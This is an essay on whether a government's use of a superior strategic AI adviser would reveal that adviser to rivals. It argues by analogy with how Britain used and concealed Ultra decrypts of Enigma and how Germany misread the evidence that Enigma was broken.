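# How acting on superior strategic advice can reveal the AI behind it

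## Why using a secret advantage can expose it

A state benefits from a secret advantage only by acting on it, and its rivals can watch what it does. If its ships or armies are in the right place too often, an enemy has reason to ask how it knew where to send them. The best-known case is from the Second World War, when Britain read Germany's ciphers and had to use what it learned without letting Germany find out. A state might face the same problem if it took advice from an AI system far better at strategy than anything its rivals had. Its decisions might improve enough for other states to notice, guess the reason and try to steal, match or sabotage the system.

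Convoy HX 226 is an example of the wartime version. In February 1943 it was crossing the North Atlantic to Britain. On the 16th, German codebreakers read a message that gave its position, and the U-boat command moved one line of submarines north to meet it and a second line into the gap. British codebreakers read that order on the 17th. The Allies sent the convoy around the north of both lines, and the U-boats attacked other ships. The historian Jürgen Rohwer describes these events in one of the three talks in *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977). Beesly and Knowles, who gave the other two, had tracked U-boats during the war, Beesly in London and Knowles in Washington.

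The turn saved the ships, but it also risked revealing that the Allies were reading German messages. A convoy has no ordinary reason to turn away from empty sea just after submarines have been ordered there. The Germans could see many of these turns because they were reading Allied routing messages, and Knowles, who ran the American side of the tracking, recalled that they "became suspicious of these route changes". If they had concluded that their ciphers were broken, they could have replaced them, and later convoys would have sailed without the kind of warning that saved HX 226.

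### Enigma and Ultra

Enigma was a family of cipher machines first sold commercially by a German company, and the German armed forces adopted improved versions. As the operator typed, wired wheels turned and scrambled each letter differently. A receiver with the same settings could reverse the process. The main naval model took three wheels from a stock of eight, which alone allowed 336 arrangements, and the operator also set the wheels' rings, their starting positions and a plugboard. The Germans believed that anyone searching for the settings would find them too late to matter. Polish mathematicians had worked out the army and air force machines before the war. The British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park built on their work and on documents from the French secret service, and the capture of a submarine, U-110, in May 1941 enabled it to read the main naval cipher.

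Ultra was the codename for intelligence from decrypting the more important enemy ciphers (Hinsley, 1992, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*). It had large gaps. The Germans changed the cipher settings daily, so the codebreakers at Bletchley had to find the new ones each day, and orders sent by landline never reached them. Beesly, deputy head of the London tracking room, judged that anything more than 48 hours old was usually useful only as background.

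Ultra was still very valuable. U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June 1941, and 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year, once Bletchley was reading the naval cipher. Hinsley cites an estimate that reading the cipher saved about 350 ships. Part of the fall came from Germany moving a third of its operational U-boats to the Mediterranean, though Hinsley attributes that move to Ultra too. These gains depended on Germany not knowing that its cipher had been broken. Bray (1994) remarks in *Ultra in the Atlantic*, when introducing the US Navy's own history of the campaign, that any hint of codebreaking would lead the enemy to change its codes.

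In *The rational timing of surprise*, Axelrod (1979) groups cracked ciphers with spies, double agents and new weapons as resources that can surprise an opponent, but usually only at the risk of being revealed. Their owner has to decide whether to use them now or save them for when more is at stake.

### An adviser in place of a codebreaker

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, added a possible new item to that list in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagined a data centre full of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel laureate, advising a government on geopolitical strategy. He called it a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany in 1871 through well-timed wars and careful alliances. He expects such AI to make diplomacy, military strategy, research and economic policy substantially more effective. He fears that if one country's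 military controlled it and other countries had nothing equivalent, that country would constantly outsmart them. The term *advisory AI* covers any AI system that advises a state's leaders on such matters.

Almost no one has written about whether an advisory AI's success would reveal the AI, so any answer has to rely on analogy. The analogy matters only if the advice can be good enough for others to notice its effects.

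Militaries already use AI for lower-level planning. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI tools to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages. These tools help with fighting a war, while Bismarck's gift lay more in choosing which wars to fight and when to stop.

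There is little evidence on strategy itself. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) gave strategic scenarios to three commercial models (Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini), had them respond to one another's moves, and then discussed the results with them. The exercises suggested a world in which AI agents trade dozens of moves a day, probing for advantage, and even models aware of the danger of escalation get drawn towards conflict. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because it rests on a small number of queries and scenarios. The exercises also set models against each other, so they don't measure how much better a model's advice would be than that of a good human staff.

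*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, also lists what would enable AI to exceed people at devising strategy and negotiating tactics among the main unknowns. It describes one way such an advantage could work. Suppose a move looks attractive for three steps and turns out badly on the fourth. A planner who can see only three steps ahead will take it, while one who can see five can set such traps repeatedly, and the losing side might not see why it keeps getting caught. The advantage would appear suddenly, once one side could plan far enough ahead to see past the trap.

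Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, doubts that AI will get that far. In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, April 2026), he calls it "a dangerous illusion" to believe that AI acting alone can beat human judgement in strategic decisions. Some of his reasons concern data. Closed states such as North Korea are hard to spy on, adversaries plant false information, and a system trained on the past will tend to miss what has no precedent. CIA analysts made that mistake in 1962, when they reasoned that the Soviet Union had never put offensive missiles in a place like Cuba and concluded that it had not done so then. His deeper reason is that political events are not determined in advance and governments react to one another's moves, so a forecast can change the events it predicts.

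These are good reasons to doubt that any machine will foresee everything. They are weaker reasons to doubt an AI adviser, which only has to give better advice than the rival is getting, while people still make the decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, the journal article on which the essay draws, Brenner (2026) concedes that AI will improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting. If the improvement stays modest, though, using the advice is less likely to expose the AI, because a slight advantage is hard to tell from ordinary competence.

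Leaders can also waste good advice. In 1942 the head of the Royal Navy rejected his intelligence officer's correct judgement that the battleship Tirpitz had not left harbour to attack convoy PQ 17. He ordered the convoy to scatter, with disastrous results. A government that sometimes overrules its advisory AI will have a more ordinary-looking record, but it will make worse decisions.

### What exposure requires

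Using a source harms its holder through exposure only if a rival completes four steps. The rival has to notice that the holder is doing better, conclude that luck does not explain the improvement, and identify the right cause, when a spy, a new sensor or a talented general might account for the same results. Then it has to do something that it would not have done anyway. This breakdown is an inference from the wartime record, which includes cases where a rival missed a step and cases where one nearly completed all four.

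In the spring of 1943, the German U-boat command noticed a pattern in the convoys it was missing but did not discover the cause. *Defeat in the North Atlantic*, a chapter of the declassified US Navy history, describes weeks of these failures. By early May the command had realised that convoys were slipping past to the south, and it set up new patrol lines to block those routes. On 18 May Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German navy, told his crews that the enemy had gained its lead through radar. Radar did explain part of the Allied success, but Dönitz's account left out the Allies' reading of German ciphers.

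The Allies had more success detecting that their own cipher had been broken. German codebreakers had been reading the Allied convoy cipher, and Dönitz used what they learned to move his submarines. An unsigned account on the history site Weapons and Warfare describes how an American naval intelligence officer, Lieutenant McMahan, spotted a decrypted order in March 1943 in which Dönitz cancelled instructions only hours old and sent his boats on a radically different course. McMahan reasoned that only a decrypted Allied diversion order could have prompted the change, so he asked to see the messages to the convoys and found the diversion order. Rohwer mentions a more direct clue, a signal to the U-boats that referred openly to German radio intelligence. In June the Allies changed their ciphers, and the German codebreakers lost nearly all their access.

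Even in that case, the discovery may have hurried a change that was coming anyway. According to the same unsigned account, Britain had devised a more secure system by 1941 and was slowly producing and distributing it. Early in 1942, Germany gave its Atlantic U-boats a separate cipher called Triton. This was the worst setback for Ultra in the Atlantic, but it owed little to exposure. Rohwer attributes the change mainly to the growth in radio traffic, from 310 U-boat messages a day in 1940 to 1,200 in 1942, which made it unwise to send so many messages under the same settings.

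Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of four steps can understate the danger. If each step had, for illustration, a 70% chance of happening once the previous ones had, the whole chain would happen about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). But a holder that often uses its source gives the rival many chances to discover it. A defector can also reveal the source without the rival having to infer anything from results. And a rival can take easy precautions on suspicion alone. In 1942 the Germans, fearing that someone had compromised their ciphers, issued a new codebook for short signals and added a second layer of encipherment to map positions.

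The early steps look harder for the rival when the secret is an advisory AI. The Germans had many similar cases to compare because convoys crossed the Atlantic every week, whereas treaties and wars are rare and take years to judge. Pruet and colleagues note that advances made inside a small data centre may be essentially invisible from outside, which would leave the rival with little evidence beyond the holder's conduct. However, the last step, the rival's response, could be much more violent. In the simple two-country scenario that Pruet and colleagues describe, the country that is behind can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI, and its incentive to strike grows if AI brings a decisive advantage suddenly rather than gradually.

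### Where the comparison with Ultra breaks

Ultra came from the enemy's own signals, so Germany could shut Bletchley out by changing a cipher, even without knowing how Bletchley worked. The Triton cipher showed how much damage this could do. U-boats intercepted 4% of North Atlantic convoys in the summer of 1941, when Bletchley was reading their signals with little delay, and 18% in the rest of that year, when the decrypts came later. Rohwer puts the figure at 34% for the second half of 1942, when Triton was unbroken and there were barely more submarines on the routes. The loss was sudden but reversible. Bletchley broke Triton that December, after ten months, and needed only about ten days to recover when the Germans brought a fourth wheel into use in March 1943.

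A rival can change its cipher to stop codebreaking, but it has no comparable defence against an adviser's better judgement. It can build an equally good adviser, or steal or sabotage the holder's, but these options all take time or carry serious risk. It could also become wary, because a state that believes a superior strategist is behind every offer it receives cannot tell fair offers from traps and has reason to reject both. This last response is conjecture, but it would make it harder for the holder to reach agreements. Britain did not face this problem in the Atlantic because it was not negotiating with the U-boats.

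Information and judgement overlap. During the ten months of Triton, the London tracking room under Rodger Winn went on forecasting U-boat movements from direction-finding, sightings and Winn's sense of how Dönitz thought. His deputy, Beesly, believed these forecasts achieved a good deal, and no change of cipher could have stopped them. The interception figures suggest that they achieved much less than decrypts had. An advisory AI would likewise depend partly on what it could learn about the rival. Pruet and colleagues think AI might one day infer from a government's patterns of behaviour roughly what its leaders said in private. A rival that suspected this could vary its habits and feed the system false signs, which would make the advice less useful but would not stop it.

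Exposure of an advisory AI would therefore probably harm its holder less in the first week than a change of cipher harmed Britain, but it could do more harm over the following years. The holder might also take longer to realize it had lost its advantage. Bletchley knew at once when it could no longer read a cipher, but a government may go on thinking it is ahead after a rival has quietly built an equally good adviser.

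People disagree about how the holder should handle this risk. Some think it should guard the source, as Britain did with strict rules on who could see Ultra and how they could act on it. Others expect rivals to credit the holder's success to something else, as Dönitz did. A third view is that exposure would change little because rivals already know how fast AI is improving and are already racing, even if companies' internal models are well ahead of the public ones. Still others would reveal the advantage on purpose, because it can't deter rivals who don't know about it.

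## The case for guarding the source: how Britain used and hid Ultra

Britain and the United States set out the argument for restraint in their joint rules on Ultra, which took effect in April 1944. The text survives in *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT* (communications intelligence), a once top-secret study from the archives of the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency. The two countries warned that a captured paper, a prisoner's remark or a careless operation could give Ultra away, and that a leak at one point could "dry up the source all over the world". An officer who used a decrypt rashly might win one engagement but deprive commanders everywhere of the source. The rules therefore forbade anyone to risk it for a "momentary tactical advantage".

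### How states had lost sources

British codebreakers had seen this happen. In May 1927 the British government wanted to break off relations with the Soviet Union, which it accused of spying and subversion. Police raided the London offices of Arcos, a Soviet trading company, but found little to justify the break, so ministers read out decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament and published them. Moscow then moved its diplomatic messages to one-time pads, and Britain read almost no important ones again before the Second World War. A one-time pad is a set of random numbers that a clerk uses to encipher one message and then destroys, leaving codebreakers no repeated pattern to work on. flyingpenguin's *When Vodka Cracked the Code*, a blog post on the papers of the codebreaker John Tiltman, quotes his recollection that even when Soviet clerks made mistakes with their pads, the British "were hardly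 able to read anything at all" beyond one or two stereotyped messages.

Another disclosure came in March 1927, when hundreds of political decrypts by Room 40, the British navy's codebreaking office in the First World War, reached German hands. NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960) cites captured documents showing that Germany began urgently strengthening its military and diplomatic ciphers a few weeks later. One result was the plugboard Enigma, the type of machine that Bletchley later had to defeat. German radio traffic showed no change at the time, so Britain had no warning. The timing doesn't prove that the disclosure caused this work. *Delusions of Intelligence*, Ratcliff's history of Enigma's security, notes that the German navy had adopted the machine the year before. The disclosure may only have hurried improvements that were coming anyway.

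Germany lost the ability to read the Allied convoy cipher in 1943, after its U-boats' movements made American codebreakers suspect that it was doing so. According to *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking unit, OP-20-G, the Americans could not prove this until May, when they decrypted a German order giving the position and speed of convoy HX 237. The position was within about two miles of the one the convoy's escort had reported for the same hour, and the speed was almost the same. The history argues that the U-boat command sacrificed the source by passing so much decrypted information to its crews, just when its fleet had become too weak to profit from it.

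In all three cases the other side had written proof. Soviet officials could read their own telegrams in a British government publication, and the Americans found an Allied position report inside a German order. Suspicious movements alone had led only to a worried memorandum. This is some reassurance for a holder that acts on its source without quoting it, and it suggests that the Ultra rules needed to cover paperwork as much as operations.

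### How the Ultra rules worked

Very few people in the field knew that Ultra existed. At an army headquarters, normally only the commander, the chief of staff, their deputies, and the senior intelligence and operations officers received it. Each recipient signed a form confirming that he had read the rules and understood the penalties for breaking them. Small teams called Special Liaison Units held the ciphers used to send Ultra and kept lists of who could see it. At headquarters closer to the front, they also took the messages back and destroyed them. The rules also discouraged moving an officer who knew a lot about Ultra to a post where the enemy might capture him.

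In the early years Britain hid the source even from many people who received the intelligence. It credited the decrypts to secret agents, often to "Boniface", an imaginary spy in the German command offices. A German who read a stray report would then have reason to hunt for a traitor rather than change the cipher. But the cover story also misled British officials. Tiltman recalled for the NSA study that some officials knew the truth and used the reports properly, while others guessed it and sometimes used them improperly, and no one had the authority to stop them. The rest believed in the agents and threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels". Britain had dropped the cover story by the end of 1943, apparently for political reasons and not because it had failed to hide the source.

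Commanders who did know about Ultra could act on it only if they had a second source that would explain the action. Ratcliff's examples are a prisoner's interrogation and a direction-finding fix, which locates a radio transmitter by taking bearings on its signal from several places. If there was no second source, the Allies had to create one before attacking, by sending aircraft or patrols to look for the ship or position that a decrypt had revealed. Under the companion rules for lower-grade ciphers, the search was supposed to happen early enough, and in such a way, that the enemy would think it had prompted the attack.

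Cover of this kind did not always prevent suspicion. By March 1943 Allied aircraft, with help from decrypts, had stopped the convoys that supplied the German and Italian armies in Tunisia. After one attack, the German air command there reported that someone must have betrayed the convoy's course, because Allied bombers and warships had been waiting in an area where no Allied warships had appeared for weeks. The Germans blamed traitors in the Italian high command, according to the magazine site HistoryNet. The Allies' success had not looked like luck, but they could keep reading the cipher because the Germans settled on the wrong explanation.

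Orders to units outside the Ultra circle had to leave out anything that could only have come from a decrypt, such as the exact time of an enemy operation or the name of a ship. Staff officers in the Mediterranean found a way to pass on facts they could not attribute. If a decrypt showed that a particular German division was heading for the front, and no prisoner or photograph hinted at it, they would write that the enemy's casualties made reinforcement likely and name five divisions that might come, including the right one. They could become more definite as other evidence arrived.

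Liaison officers who handled Ultra thought it was most valuable as a guide to other intelligence work. One of them called it "the guide and the censor" of conclusions drawn from less secret evidence. At the US Ninth Air Force, radio listeners noticed that whenever German jets flew, ordinary fighters were also in the air behind the lines for no obvious reason. Ultra decrypts revealed that the fighters were protecting the jets' airfields during take-off and landing. The staff could then issue this explanation as a guess based on the radio evidence, which was genuine but open to several plausible readings.

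Some actions needed no cover. When Allied aircraft were bombing villages behind the front every day and a decrypt placed a German division in one of them, the Allies only had to add that village to the next list of targets.

### Coventry

Many people know Ultra through the story that Churchill sacrificed Coventry to keep the secret. More than 500 German bombers attacked the city on the night of 14 November 1940, according to Anglotopia (2025), a podcast that interviewed the historian Chris Smith about the raid. Frederick Winterbotham, who had helped to organise the distribution of Ultra, told the story in *The Ultra Secret* (1974). He wrote that the city's name had arrived in a decrypt at three o'clock on the afternoon of the raid and that he had telephoned it to Downing Street. The Churchill Centre's *Winston Churchill and the Bombing of Coventry* points out that Winterbotham was writing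 entirely from memory. Anthony Cave Brown presented the story as fact in *Bodyguard of Lies* (1975).

The evidence is against the story. The history blog Strange History (2015) credits the early rebuttal to N. E. Evans, whose 1976 journal article showed that decrypts had revealed a coming raid called Moonlight Sonata but had not clearly identified its target. A decrypt of 12 November did name Coventry, along with Wolverhampton and Birmingham, but nothing in that message linked it to Moonlight Sonata, and on the morning before the raid the Air Ministry still expected an attack on London, according to the International Churchill Society (2009). R. V. Jones, an intelligence officer who received the same decrypts as Winterbotham, denied that any message naming the city came in that afternoon, and remembered wondering on his way home that night where the bombers would go.

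Codebreakers on duty that day told the historian Michael Smith that they had failed to break the relevant cipher. The Week's *History detective* summarises their testimony and adds that Churchill ordered stronger air defences around London, which makes sense only if he thought London was the target. He could have done little for Coventry anyway. The International Churchill Society (2013) notes that the RAF's night fighters in 1940 were mostly radarless Hurricanes and slow converted bombers, which had no chance of stopping a concentrated raid. Historians now generally reject Winterbotham's version, although David Irving repeated it in 1991. That version also misrepresents the rules, which were meant to let commanders act on Ultra behind a cover.

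### What secrecy cost

The real harm from secrecy was less dramatic and came mostly from people not knowing enough. After the war, the congressional committee that investigated Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor criticised how tightly Washington had held its decrypts of Japanese messages. Officials had treated the fact that they had broken the codes as more important than what the messages contained, so many policymakers never learned things they needed to know. The majority of the committee thought that careful paraphrasing could have protected the source. The US Army and Navy changed their practice soon after the attack.

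Orders that come without reasons are also easier to ignore. In January 1943 the Allies routed a convoy of fuel tankers south of the Azores because decrypts had shown U-boats gathering to the north. The escort commander went north anyway because he needed calmer water for refuelling. Knowles, whose talk appears in Beesly and colleagues, recalled that only two tankers reached port and said the disaster still haunted him. Secrecy may not fully explain the commander's decision, because he had just come from the British section that routed convoys and must have had some idea why it changed their courses.

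Allies without access to Ultra had trouble trusting conclusions they could not check. French troops serving under an American army group in 1944 and 1945 had no such access. For about six months the French protested at American estimates that the German forces facing them had about a quarter of their strength, because they believed the Germans outnumbered them four to one. They accepted the estimates only as these proved reliable. In the Pacific, the commander of an American corps wanted to see all the Ultra material himself, and his liaison officer warned that corps would resist any policy that gave them only the vaguer version in operational orders.

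Secrecy did not cause every failure to use Ultra. In September 1944 decrypts showed German armoured divisions refitting around Arnhem, where British paratroops were about to land. Officers at Montgomery's headquarters who were entitled to see Ultra still failed to draw the right conclusion. In the dispute over Crete, it is also hard to tell whether the secrecy rules or bad judgement was at fault.

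### Crete, 1941

In May 1941 General Bernard Freyberg commanded the Allied troops defending Crete. *Enigma decrypts and the Battle of Crete* (2016) quotes a decrypt that gave the German plan in detail, including a parachute landing to take the airfield at Maleme. When the Germans attacked on 20 May, most of Freyberg's troops were along the beaches and not at the airfields. The Germans captured Maleme and then the island.

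His son, Lord Freyberg, maintained in *The truth about Crete* (1991), a letter to the *Spectator*, that General Wavell, the commander in the Middle East, had forbidden his father to redeploy because the information came from Ultra alone. On 12 May his father warned that he could not hold Crete unless the rule changed. According to the son, Wavell replied that the authorities in England would rather lose Crete than endanger the secret. Only London could relax the rule. Hinsley, the official historian of British wartime intelligence, had written to Lord Freyberg that the rules were probably even stricter in 1941 than later.

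Hinsley's remark supports the view that the rules were generally strict, but it doesn't show that Wavell gave this order. Lord Freyberg cited a letter he owned from Wavell as proof that his father had known about Ultra and had orders not to mention it to anyone else on Crete. For the ban on moving troops, he relied heavily on what his father had told him shortly before dying in 1963. He described Wavell's final refusal but did not quote it.

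Most critics have blamed Freyberg's judgement. Antony Beevor argued that he misread the decrypts, and a retrospective in the NZ Herald describes the charge that he stayed focused on an attack from the sea. The decrypt did mention that some German units would come by sea. Stubbs, a retired RAF officer writing in the service's own journal, blames New Zealand commanders for putting their soldiers in the wrong places. Bennett, who worked at Bletchley and wrote some of the signals sent to Freyberg, thinks the course of the battle is clear but the use of the intelligence is still disputed. Historians now accept that Freyberg had good warning of the German plan and knew where the warning came from, but they have not generally accepted that the Ultra rule explains where he put his troops.

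Even a strict reading of the rule should have left him some freedom to act. Months earlier, the brigadier then in charge of the island had identified the probable paratroop landing zones without Ultra. Guarding an airfield against airborne attack is an ordinary precaution, and it is hard to see how the Germans could have deduced from it that Britain was reading Enigma. If Wavell did forbid the move, his caution did very little to protect Ultra.

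### The refuelling meetings, 1943

Two years later Britain and the United States disagreed about how boldly to use decrypts against U-boat tankers. These large submarines, nicknamed "milk cows", refuelled other U-boats in remote parts of the ocean so that they could stay at sea longer. Decrypts could reveal where they would meet. Sinking a tanker would shorten many patrols, but aircraft arriving over an empty stretch of ocean at the right moment would be harder to explain than a convoy's change of course.

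In the spring of 1943 the British resisted American proposals to attack the meetings. Weapons and Warfare quotes their argument that if Ultra failed then, shipping losses would rise "by anything from 50 to 100%". Britain depended on its convoys for survival, and Knowles later conceded that the British "had so much more to lose". The risk fell in late May, when Dönitz pulled his submarines out of the North Atlantic. By then the US Navy also had small aircraft carriers that could bring planes within reach of the meetings.

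Knowles described one later American attack, on a U-boat tanker and a group of other U-boats in the western South Atlantic. His cover was a doubtful aircraft sighting and a partial direction-finding fix. As he remembered it, the attack sank the tanker and two of the others. Winn, his British counterpart, signalled him "Too true to be good". The commander of a U-boat that escaped questioned the security of German communications, but the high command trusted its cipher and took no action.

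The gamble succeeded in that the Allies kept the source, but it may have achieved less than its reputation suggests. chris-intel-corner (2012), a blog on wartime intelligence, quotes the naval historian Clay Blair on the summer of 1943, when the Allies sank nine of the twelve U-boat tankers then in service. According to a formerly top-secret American study that Blair cites, decrypts helped to sink only two of the nine. Aircraft patrolling the Bay of Biscay and planes from the small carriers did most of the damage. If these figures are right, the Germans had few suspicious sinkings to explain, so their lack of reaction is weak evidence that the Allies could have attacked many more meetings without being found out.

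The NSA study concluded that the late-war rules adequately protected the source while still allowing the fullest use of it. The secret survived partly because the Germans were confident in Enigma. An attack with such thin cover might have revealed the source to a more suspicious enemy.

### What the holder of an advisory AI could copy

Much of the wartime system would probably also work for hiding an advisory AI, though this is an inference. A government could let only a few people use the AI and give subordinates instructions that don't mention it. It would need to be especially careful with text, because a leaked transcript or a passage copied into a diplomatic note would give a rival the kind of written proof that led Britain to lose access to Soviet telegrams.

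It could also use the AI as a guide and censor. Human staff would draft several proposals, each with ordinary arguments behind it, and the AI would tell the leader which to choose. A spy who stole the chosen proposal would find competent human work. But the AI could not suggest anything the staff had not thought of, which might exclude its best ideas. Routine decisions would be easier to disguise than rare ones, just as one more village on a daily bombing list attracted no attention.

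The second-source rule would not transfer so well to AI advice. A decrypt usually reported a fact that others could observe. If a message gave a ship's position, an aircraft could find the ship there, so the cover story was true but incomplete. Advice, however, is a judgement about what to do. Suppose an AI recommends giving way in a fishing dispute now because the concession will split a hostile alliance in three years. The government can check the facts behind the recommendation, but they may all be public already, and reconnaissance cannot provide a second source for the conclusion the AI drew from them.

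The closest substitute for a reconnaissance aircraft is a person or institution that might have had the idea, such as a minister known for shrewdness or a research institute that publishes the proposal first. That could explain one excellent decision, but it would be less convincing for a long series of them, because rivals have usually watched the minister for years and know roughly how good he is. A reconnaissance aircraft can plausibly find a convoy every week.

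A government would also lose more by not acting on an AI's advice than Britain did by not acting on a decrypt. A decrypt that commanders could not act on still improved their picture of the enemy and helped with other decisions, while advice that a government never follows is worth much less. Following advice usually requires ministers, diplomats and sometimes a legislature to agree, and they will want reasons. Even under American command, the French army took half a year to trust estimates whose basis it could not see. To get agreement faster, a leader would have to tell more people about the AI or defend its advice with weaker arguments than the real ones.

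## The case that rivals misread success: why Germany kept trusting Enigma

The Ultra rules were based on the assumption that one careless success could give the source away. Germany's conduct suggests that this was too pessimistic. German officers repeatedly noticed that the Allies knew too much, but Ratcliff describes numerous wartime inquiries in which investigators concluded that Enigma was secure and traced the leaks to almost anything else, including Germany's own radio operators. *Search for Security*, Ratcliff's article on the naval inquiries, finds that the investigators used flawed methods and refused to take fairly obvious signs seriously. They blamed Allied agents and, most of all, radar and other ship-locating devices.

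If rivals normally behave this way, success is less likely to expose the holder of an advisory AI. A rival that sees a run of good decisions will look for a cause it already believes in and will usually find one.

### Two inquiries by Admiral Maertens

In late September 1941 a British submarine surprised several U-boats meeting in a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands. The British had captured U-570 the month before, so the Germans had reason to worry about lost cipher papers. Vice-Admiral Erhard Maertens examined the cipher's security that October and found no problem. *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985) discusses his verdict. Ultra had also helped the British sink the battleship Bismarck that May. The Germans blamed that loss on loose talk and secret agents, according to *Misplaced trust in signal security* (Times Higher Education, 2007),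 a review of Ratcliff's book.

Early in 1943 Dönitz asked Maertens to investigate again, and Weapons and Warfare gives the reasoning of this second inquiry in more detail. In January the U-boats had searched the routes to Britain for two and a half weeks without finding a convoy. In February, apart from chance sightings, only single boats at the ends of the patrol lines saw any, as though the convoys were steering around the lines. Allied destroyers had come upon a U-boat tanker refuelling an Italian submarine far from any destroyer base or normal convoy route. German codebreakers were also reading Allied reports of U-boat positions, and some were worryingly accurate. One from April placed twenty submarines in an area that held eighteen.

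Maertens had an answer for each kind of evidence. The Allied reports themselves credited direction-finding. Papers from a French Resistance radio station showed that agents were reporting when U-boats left port and whether they were bound for the North or South Atlantic, so the Allies could estimate the rest. The British had only vague information about two groups of submarines, and Maertens argued that codebreaking would have given them exact information. He thought that, at worst, the Allies had captured some cipher material and used it to read a few messages.

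On 2 February the Germans recovered a new type of radar from a British bomber that had come down at Rotterdam. It worked on a wavelength of 9.7 centimetres, and the U-boats' warning receivers, tuned to about 1.5 metres, could not pick it up. Dönitz had no evidence yet that the Allies were using it in the mid-Atlantic but could not rule it out. He wrote in his war diary that the enemy seemed to be finding his boats mainly by airborne radar, apart from "two or three doubtful cases".

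### Where the reasoning went wrong

Maertens relied on the Allies' own reports to explain how they knew U-boat positions. Allied rules kept any hint of a decrypt out of those reports, so they would have named direction-finding as the source whether or not Enigma was secure. Germany's own codebreaking made the mistake easier, because an intercepted secret report seems more trustworthy than a public statement.

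The argument from vagueness was flawed because a codebreaker does not always know everything the sender knows. The Germans disguised map positions before enciphering them, and the Allies could not read these positions as easily as the Germans could until they captured the key to the disguise with U-505 in June 1944. A solved message could therefore still leave the Allies unsure where a submarine was going. Allied commanders also deliberately obscured what they knew. A state that uses a good source imperfectly or late can look much like one that has only a mediocre source.

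Each of Maertens's explanations also covered only part of the evidence. An agent in a French port could report that a boat had sailed, but not where it would be three weeks later. Direction-finding works only when a boat transmits. On 27 April Dönitz found it disquieting that the Allies had located five U-boats around a refuelling area where nobody had used a radio for several days. Radar might have filled that gap. But by then the official account relied on several separate leaks, each covering what the others could not, while a broken cipher would have explained nearly all the evidence.

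Maertens deserves some defence, because the overall record was harder to read than these incidents suggest. Two convoys out of three escaped detection in August and September 1942, when Bletchley could not read the U-boat cipher. Fewer than half escaped in the first five months of 1943, when it often could. By then Germany had more submarines on patrol and the Allies had more aircraft, escorts and radar, so the effect of codebreaking may have been impossible to isolate from the results alone. An officer who had searched the figures for that effect might have concluded that there was none. This seems to me the best evidence for the misreading argument, since it doesn't depend on anyone being foolish.

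### Looking for thieves and traitors

The navy's defences reflected the same expectation. *German Naval Ciphers* (1944), a US Navy study, notes that the German rules for Enigma dealt with capture and betrayal but made no allowance for enemy codebreakers. Clerks kept the key lists in safes, and the printers used soluble ink so that seawater would destroy the lists. The navy trusted the sheer number of ways an operator could encipher a given message, which the study calculated at about 9 × 10²², far too many to try one by one.

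Enigma's plugboard alone allowed more than 140 trillion arrangements for each wheel order, but the Allies built an electrical circuit that could test them all at once against a guess at part of the message. The codebreakers based these guesses on German habits, such as repeating stock phrases.

In August 1943 the Germans came close to the truth. Their military intelligence service passed on a report, received through Switzerland from a source in the US Navy Department, that the Allies had been reading orders to U-boats for several months. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an article from an internal NSA journal, adds that the Germans had also noticed Allied forces turning up at every one of their meetings at sea between 3 and 11 August.

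The naval security staff replied that continuous reading was out of the question, according to *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department of the Navy* (2014), a blog post that reproduces the file. They accepted that the Allies might have taken cipher papers from a sunken U-boat, and they ordered an emergency change of settings. To make the change, officers opened a sealed envelope containing a codeword and used its letters to shift the printed settings by fixed amounts. Someone with a stolen key list but not the codeword would then have had to test eight wheel orders and 26 plugboard arrangements. The change was a poor defence against the Allies, who were working out the settings from the messages themselves and did not need the printed list.

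The division of German intelligence made it harder to put the clues together. In 1939 the army found decrypts and other papers showing that Polish codebreakers had been reading Enigma before the war. It tightened its procedures and increased plugboard connections from six pairs to ten. Later, captured Polish officers confirmed the story but could not explain the method, and their interrogators decided that the danger had passed. Meyer believes that the navy did not know about the Polish case and that the armed forces' cipher office did not know about the warning from Washington, though he records that naval representatives attended some of the interrogations.

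*German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) shows that some of Germany's best mathematicians worked on ciphers. But they were spread across six organisations, most of which cooperated little, and the paper attributes Germany's failure to judge Enigma correctly to how it used their talent.

The navy also let the people responsible for the cipher decide whether it was safe, so they would have had to fault their own work to conclude that it wasn't. In the spring of 1943, Dönitz replaced Maertens with Maertens's chief of staff, Ludwig Stummel, who also maintained that Enigma was unbreakable. According to OP-20-G's *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, one of the sections under Stummel in late 1944 handled both naval ciphers and their security.

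Britain made a similar mistake. The Allies' success in surprising Germany in North Africa in November 1942 strengthened the Admiralty's belief that its ciphers were secure, even though Germany was reading the main convoy cipher. British codebreakers learned of the breach from German messages in December. Britain's mistake is a reason not to attribute Germany's trust in Enigma to a national failing.

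### Heinz Bonatz and the silence after the war

Captain Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, still denied in 1970 that the Allies had broken Enigma. Three years earlier, a Polish book had described how Polish codebreakers solved it, and former German officers had dismissed the account as "wishful thinking". Bonatz accepted that the Allies had taken machines from captured U-boats but insisted that the navy had prepared for that. He had talked with specialists from the other side and believed they had confirmed the cipher's security. He was sure the Allies would have boasted about breaking it. He also argued that his own service would have seen signs of the break in the Allied messages it deciphered.

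Bonatz got all of this evidence from people who were keeping a secret. Former Allied specialists could not tell him the truth, and the Allies sent Ultra to commanders in separate ciphers, not in the convoy traffic that his service read best. He took their silence as evidence that Enigma was secure, but it mostly showed how well they followed the secrecy rules. According to Ratcliff, the 1974 publication of *The Ultra Secret*, an insider's account, reversed the German position, which years of suspicious sinkings had not changed.

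### Suspicion can hurt without discovery

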